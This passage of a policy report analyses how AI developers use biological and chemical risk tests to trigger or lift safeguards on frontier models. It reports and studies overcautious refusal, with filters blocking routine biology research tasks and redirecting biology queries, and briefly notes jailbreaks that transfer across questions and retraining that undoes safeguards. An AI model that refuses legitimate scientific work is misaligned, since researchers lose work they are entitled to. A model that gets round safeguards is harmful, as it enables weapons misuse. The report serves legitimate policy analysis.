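Their last complaint was that no third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities, or at least that Anthropic had not disclosed any such assessment. METR had tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, so outside testing before release was possible. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A doubtful verdict on CB-2 doesn't trigger this requirement, although the trust that oversees the company can ask for a review.

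The reviewers were probably right to accept the conclusion and criticise the process. A mistake would have had limited effects this time because the CB-1 protections were staying in place either way. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed CB-2, it planned to extend protections of at least that strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. But Anthropic's confidence has fallen as its models have improved, and a few expert opinions will be a weak basis for clearing a model that is closer to the CB-2 threshold.

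### OpenAI's "treated as High"

OpenAI once used something like a post-mitigation score to clear models for release. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed release only if a model's risk rating after mitigation was Medium or lower. The rating was a judgement that could take account of how well the safeguards worked, so this requirement was harder to meet than one based on a low multiple-choice test score. But it still gave the company a reason to want a low post-mitigation result.

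In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using the pair of ratings and began asking separately whether a model has reached High capability and whether its safeguards are good enough for that level. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat.

To answer the first question, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score levels that would suggest a model has crossed the threshold. It can follow the tests with slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. It aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, such as the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested.

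Low results can end the inquiry under this system, as they did when OpenAI decided in April 2025 that o3 and o4-mini were below High. Three months later, it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for a user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry in the system card, its published account of the tests. It said that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It took the same position in August for GPT-5's reasoning model.

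Treating a model as High in this way is nearly the same decision Anthropic had made about Opus 4. Both companies acted on troubling but inconclusive evidence.

The drawback is that the precautionary rating can become permanent without anyone finding out whether it was right. Once a company treats each new leading model as High, further tests of how much the model helps novices no longer change its decision. A low score can then affect only the decision about the next level up. For OpenAI, that level is Critical, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The same is true of Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

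A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, examines this change at four companies. When a company can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, its case for safety depends on its safeguards. According to the post, some companies' protections against misuse through their own services seem adequate if they are always switched on, but others are "opaque and dubious". The post is more sceptical about security, because the companies either don't claim that they could stop hacker groups from stealing their model weights or make doubtful claims that they could.

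### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and the company runs early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold might not be dangerous yet, but it or an improved version could become so before the next round of tests.

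In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks, and it sped up its work on mitigations. That August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It added mitigations as a precaution while it kept studying whether the model had reached the critical level.

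This closely follows the rule of treating high scores as warnings, and the response to an alert can be milder than the response to a model that has definitely reached the critical level.

If a model scores below the alert threshold, the company can carry on as before until the next tests. That is safe only if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is wide enough to cover both the progress models make between tests and any ability the testers failed to draw out. Few alert thresholds would have allowed for an error as large as the one Naptime exposed in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score.

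Clearing a model also depends on testing it with its mitigations off. Google DeepMind aims to measure what a model can do with tools and other aids, but Bowen and colleagues found that it emphasised increased refusals, which can't show that a model is below an alert threshold.

### xAI's ceilings and answer rates

xAI has come closest to reversing the one-sided rule. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework with example limits for a future model's scores on several public tests:

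| Test | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best AI model in January 2025 |
| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| WMDP, cyber questions | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |
| BioLP-bench, on finding mistakes in laboratory methods | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the best model in 2024 |

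xAI wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" the model's performance was within the limits. All the limits were below what existing models could already do. A leading new model could therefore have met them only if xAI suppressed its performance, and the safeguards xAI listed included refusal training, filters and circuit breaking. In other words, xAI proposed to lower the scores and then use the lower scores to judge whether it had done enough.

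The draft's "only if" wording makes a low score necessary for adequate safeguards without making it sufficient. xAI also planned to have internal and outside testers attack the safeguards, but the draft set no standard for the results, so the score limits would have been the only measurable condition. They would also have given xAI a strong incentive to train its models for the test. The limits in the draft were examples, and xAI left the final choice for a later version.

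In August, xAI (2025) replaced the score limits with a limit on how often the model answers dangerous questions. With SecureBio's help, it had built a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To meet xAI's "risk acceptance criteria" for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI (2025) kept this limit in the December 30 version.

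This is the clearest case of a developer treating a low post-mitigation result as clearance. The answer rate suits its purpose better than the earlier limits because it measures what the safeguards do, and xAI didn't treat it as evidence that the model lacked hazardous knowledge. But a model that knew how to answer every restricted question would still pass if it declined 96% of them.

xAI's reasoning starts from the steps an attacker has to complete. In the August version, it named five areas in which it would restrict help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and laboratory methods. It hoped that blocking several necessary steps would stop an attacker even if no single safeguard was perfect.

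If an attacker needed one answer in each of the five areas, and each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting all five with one try per area would be about one in three million. But attackers can try again, and with 20 tries per area the chance rises to about 11%. It could be much higher if the tries aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on others. The answer rate also doesn't measure whether monitoring would catch someone who keeps trying.

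Small changes can also greatly affect how often a model refuses harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more of them when xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which doesn't change the weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when attacked with a set of single-message jailbreak templates. That test doesn't show how well the model would resist someone who adapts over a long conversation.

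*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that safeguards are essential to preventing misuse of Grok 4, because xAI describes the model's biology and chemistry abilities as strong. It adds that a developer has to secure the weights as well as the service. xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated attacker without government backing.

In the same 2025 frameworks, xAI made an inability argument for cyber attacks. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it relied on basic refusals and set no limit on answers. But by June 2026, xAI (2026) described leading models in general as already able to give meaningful help with cyber attacks.

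The June 2026 framework has neither the score limits nor the 1-in-20 criterion. xAI now decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable by considering the likelihood and severity of harm and adding a safety margin. It says it will check test results against other evidence, such as attacks by human experts, and consider how reliable the tests were.

xAI's framework no longer commits the company to accepting a single low score as sufficient, which is an improvement in principle. But compliance is now much harder to check, because xAI refers to risk tiers without publishing where they begin, so outsiders can't tell how much a low post-mitigation result counts. A company could follow this framework whether it spent months attacking its safeguards or only looked briefly at a refusal rate.

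### Which frameworks follow the rule

None of the four companies states the one-sided rule, so the table's last column is a judgement of how closely each framework matches it. The rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their frameworks as of 2025.

| Framework | What can start a consequence | What a low result can do | Mitigations during capability tests | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
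| Anthropic, May 2025 | Failure to show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Clear a model when other evidence agrees | Off where possible | Follows |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A judgement that a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2 | Support a finding that a model is below CB-2 | Off or relaxed | Follows |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A High rating before mitigation | Permit release if the rating after mitigation is Medium or lower | Rated both before and after | Reverses in part |
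| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evidence that a model may have reached High, even if inconclusive | Support a finding that a model is below High | Off, or almost no refusals | Follows |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A score at the alert threshold | Let work continue until the next tests | Aims for best performance, but has also cited refusals | Follows in part |
| xAI, February 2025 draft | A score above a limit | Meet the only measurable condition for adequate safeguards | On | Reverses in part |
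| xAI, August to December 2025 | An answer rate of 1 in 20 or more | Meet the stated criterion for release | On for the answer rate | Reverses |
| xAI, June 2026 | A judgement that the remaining risk is unacceptable | Count towards an overall judgement, with no published weight | Not specified | Follows in part |

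## What the one-sided rule costs and what could replace it

A developer that follows the one-sided rule must still decide how to respond to a warning. Nearly every leading model now triggers one, so the rule's practical drawbacks have become hard to ignore.

### When every model sets off the trigger

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, from the flagship Sol down to Luna, the cheapest. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three as High in biology and chemistry. Nobody can use a rating that Luna shares with Sol to decide which of the models needs the most protection.

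A saturated trigger has still shown that models of this class need safeguards. A developer that has already built filters for one model can also apply them to the next with fairly little extra work. Saturation does more harm when decisions are still open, because a score near the ceiling doesn't help decide, for example, whether a small model needs the same filters as a large one or whether the best model can now replace a rare specialist.

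One option is to raise the warning threshold on VCT from the expert average of 22.1% to, for example, 60%, which would separate some of today's models. But nobody knows how much uplift goes with a score of 60%, and a developer that picks the threshold after seeing the scores can set it just above the score of the model it wants to release. Switching to harder, more practical tests seems better, though SecureBio found GPT-5.5's results on such tasks less conclusive than its results on written questions. The old tests would remain useful as a cheap first check on small models, where a low score without mitigations is still informative.

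### Safeguards that never come off

The one-sided rule only prevents a low post-mitigation score from clearing a model. Other evidence could still clear the model, and Anthropic left open the possibility of removing Claude Opus 4's extra protections. But if a framework describes in detail what triggers safeguards and doesn't specify what would justify removing them, the safeguards will probably stay.

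False alarms then pile up. Suppose a harmless model goes through ten tests, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, and any one alarm is enough to restrict it. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A false alarm might last a few months if later evidence can reverse it. Otherwise, about two thirds of harmless models end up permanently restricted, even though each test wrongly flags them only one time in ten.

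### What biologists lose

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the safeguards stop people from doing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model instead. An update in August 2026 cut these redirects by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic conceded that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

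When Anthropic published *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes results it obtained partly with its Mythos models, it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model. Access has since widened, and Anthropic offers the model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations for life sciences research. OpenAI also gives some institutions a less restricted service, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. These programmes probably help students and small laboratories least, because they are less likely to have the necessary agreements.

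Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tried to measure how often safeguards block legitimate work, using routine tasks adapted from published research. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. Across all the systems tested, those that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more tasks with a concealed hazard (a correlation of 0.91). The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen" more than to the hazard itself. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, describes his daily experience using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

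Eight of the 16 authors, including Boyle, work at two biotechnology companies that would benefit from fewer refusals. Many of the routine tasks also use alarming vocabulary. SecureBio got a much milder result when it gave 52 models 144 harmless biology prompts. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. The models mostly refused questions closely related to dangerous subjects.

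Both results can be right, because Wintermute and colleagues set long tasks with data files, and one refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. Refusals therefore do little to hinder a student with a textbook question when using most models, but they may greatly hinder someone who studies toxins or viruses.

How much they lose also depends on the company. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models the same prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use, and refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A developer can often reduce the loss without declaring the model safe. Anthropic made its 85% cut while still believing that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift. SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% within three months, while its answers to harmless prompts were unaffected. More precise safeguards are the best answer to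 complaints about this loss, but they don't help a virologist whose ordinary work falls inside the blocked area.

An anonymous biologist makes the complaint more forcefully in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict a technology, especially through regulation, should have to prove that it is unusually dangerous, and that outsiders can't judge Anthropic's proof because they can't inspect its tests. They also list apparent mistakes in a biology benchmark that Anthropic made available, including a question about a human organ whose data seem to come from a mouse. Mistakes in that benchmark are weak evidence about the separate weapons tests, but the point about inspection is stronger. Publishing the tests could help attackers, but a company that asks scientists to put up with blocked work should let someone outside the company check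 the reasons.

Some restrictions on working scientists may not be false alarms. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after an investigation found, among other things, software for optimising the characteristics of toxins. Anthropic said the people involved were working scientists and that it did "not assert that they intended harm". It didn't name the scientists or their institutions, so outsiders can't tell whether the bans stopped something dangerous or just interrupted research.

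### What developers gain from testing

A trigger without a route to clearance also gives developers a poor reason to test. In the invented example of 1,000 models, 48% score high before mitigation and 52% score low. Let *C* be what a high score costs the developer in extra safeguards and lost sales, and *B* what it gains from a low one. Its expected gain from testing is

0.52*B* − 0.48*C*.

If a low score changes nothing, *B* is zero and testing can only lose the developer money. A developer that cares only about profit would not test voluntarily unless *B* were at least 92% of *C*.

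The simplest fix is to require safeguards on any untested model. A high score then adds no requirements for the developer, and a low score can justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly like this. But developers then benefit from low scores and may test half-heartedly to get them, so permission to use lighter safeguards has to depend on how hard the testers tried.

Direct evidence that developers test less for this reason is hard to find. SecureBio notes that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers from legal liability if they test early and deal with what they find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what each test covers, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions.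 Such a standard would make selective reporting easier to spot.

At least one developer has published information that made it look bad. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. It also raised its February estimate of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low". This is one case, about safeguards rather than knowledge scores, but it counts against the idea that developers publish only what helps them.

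A developer also has less reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of its training data if a lower score earns no credit. Yet Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers of models trained on DNA voluntarily left out virology data because they worried about creating the capability. Others can train such a model on the missing data, so leaving it out shouldn't be enough to clear the model. A developer could instead earn credit if the score stays low after such retraining. Filtering costs little compared with training, so even a small reward might be enough.

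### Thresholds that are too easy to stay below

The opposite bias is also possible. If a threshold describes a finished weapon, or something close to it, a developer needs evidence about every step of the process to show that a model has crossed it, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can safely gather all that evidence. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, says that "you can't test biology end to end" because that would mean having someone build a weapon.

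The bias can be large. Suppose an attack takes six steps, and an evaluator is 90% sure that the model could help substantially with each one. If those judgements are independent, the evaluator is only 53% sure that the model could help substantially with all six. A developer that wants 90% confidence before declaring the threshold crossed would conclude that it hasn't been. To reach 90% overall, the evaluator would need to be more than 98% sure about every step.

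Rewording a threshold can make it even harder to cross. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

This argument goes a little too far if it depends on reading Anthropic's thresholds as descriptions of a finished weapon. Both CB-1 and CB-2 concern how much a model helps, so a model could cross either while a step is still missing. A missing step may also be a real barrier. Anthropic has kept strong protections on models it judged to be below CB-2, but this extra caution was largely voluntary, and outsiders can't know whether the company would repeat it.

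One possible remedy is to keep the final thresholds and add earlier warning levels tied to bottlenecks that a developer can measure, such as how long beginners take to finish a laboratory task or how often an expert has to correct the model's advice. The developer would commit in advance to which result triggers stronger protections and, if that result occurred, would have to justify not adding them.

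For example, a warning level might require stronger safeguards if beginners with AI complete a cell culture task at least a week sooner than beginners without it. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI finished that task about six days sooner, just short of this hypothetical level. Nobody has a good way to decide whether the margin should be six days or seven. Faster cell culture may also add very little danger if the attacker then fails to produce any virus.

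More warning levels also mean more false alarms. If five independent measures each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm 23% of the time. It therefore seems best to respond to an intermediate warning level first with fuller testing and temporary safeguards, with a clear process for removing those safeguards.

### Evidence that could clear a model

The most direct evidence would come from an uplift trial using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The trial's confidence interval has to exclude any benefit large enough to worry about. Finding no significant benefit, as Active Site's trial did, isn't enough.

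A new trial would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times Active Site's size, to have an 80% chance of ruling out that AI doubles the success rate. This assumes that AI really makes no difference and that about 6.6% of people succeed without it, as in the Active Site trial. If costs rose in proportion to size, they would go from $1.9 million to about $11 million. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, but the tasks would be less like an attack. Even a large trial of beginners would leave doubt about what a skilled team could do with the model.

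Checking whether a low score survives further training is much cheaper. The retraining in the published experiments sometimes cost less than $100, although testers need hazardous data and have to guard the retrained model carefully. A low score that survives would be evidence about what people who have the weights could do with the model, unlike an ordinary post-mitigation score. However, an attacker may try a different kind of training or put the missing facts in the prompt. Most of the published durability tests also used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

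Independent assessment would make either kind of evidence more believable. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safeguards, keeps some test tasks private, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. It lets developers request the removal of confidential business information, but not of unfavourable findings. Developers have to provide time and access to their models. SecureBio had only about a week with GPT-5.5, which isn't long for difficult practical tasks.

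Testing is harder for evaluators without special access. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that people who tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which answers came from a weaker model.

Outside reviewers sometimes withhold approval. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The review was about automated research rather than biology, but it shows that an assessor can see a company's private material and still disagree with the company. Doubt remains because assessors depend on the developer for access and may share its blind spots about what an attacker would do.

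Any clearance should also have an expiry date, because the facts behind it can change. SecureBio found that, over the three months when Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts. Attackers can also learn better ways of using a model whose weights have stayed the same. Repeating the tests costs money, and a laboratory trial that takes two months would use up a third of a six-month clearance. An expiry date doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

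### A worked example

The rule below is one way to combine these pieces, with numbers invented for illustration. A model is "dangerous" here if it would at least triple a beginner's odds of success in the laboratory.

1. A model carries safeguards until its developer has tested it without mitigations.
2. After that test, the safeguards stay on if the chance of danger is 10% or more. A later high score from any version brings them back if it raises the chance to 10%.
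3. Once a model has set off this trigger, the developer may remove the safeguards only if the chance of danger falls to 2% or less. Part of the evidence must come from outside assessors who choose their own tests.
4. The clearance lapses after six months unless new tests support it.

Consider a small model that starts with a 5% chance of being dangerous. The table multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of each new result:

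| Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score before mitigation | 3 | 13.6% | Stay on |
| Low score after mitigation | 0.97 | 13.3% | Stay on |
| Trial without refusals finds no significant benefit | 0.28 | 4.1% | Stay on |
| Outside assessors find no substantial help | 0.4 | 1.7% | May come off for six months |

The low post-mitigation score lowers the chance of danger, as logic requires, but only slightly. If the trial had found a significant benefit, the likelihood ratio would have been about 15 and the chance of danger would have risen to 69%. If the assessors had mostly reread the developer's own trial, their agreement might have had a likelihood ratio of only 0.9, which would leave the chance of danger at 3.7%, and the safeguards would stay on.

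A developer could fairly object to the gap between 10% and 2%. Another model might start at 25%, score low without mitigations and end up at 4.5%, which is low enough to go without safeguards. The model in the table would still be restricted at 4.1%, even though it is slightly less likely to be dangerous. If the likelihood ratios were exactly right, there would be no good reason to treat the two models differently.

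The gap is there because the ratios are probably wrong. A developer that wants to remove safeguards can choose which trials to run, when to stop and which experts to ask, so its evidence is likely to look stronger than it is. If outside assessors made more of those choices, the threshold for clearance could move closer to 10%.

Even then, a 1.7% chance means about one in sixty models cleared on this evidence would be dangerous. That might be acceptable for a service where the developer can restore the safeguards within a day. The limit should be lower than 2% for a model that anyone can download, because no one can enforce the fourth part of the rule once people have copies.
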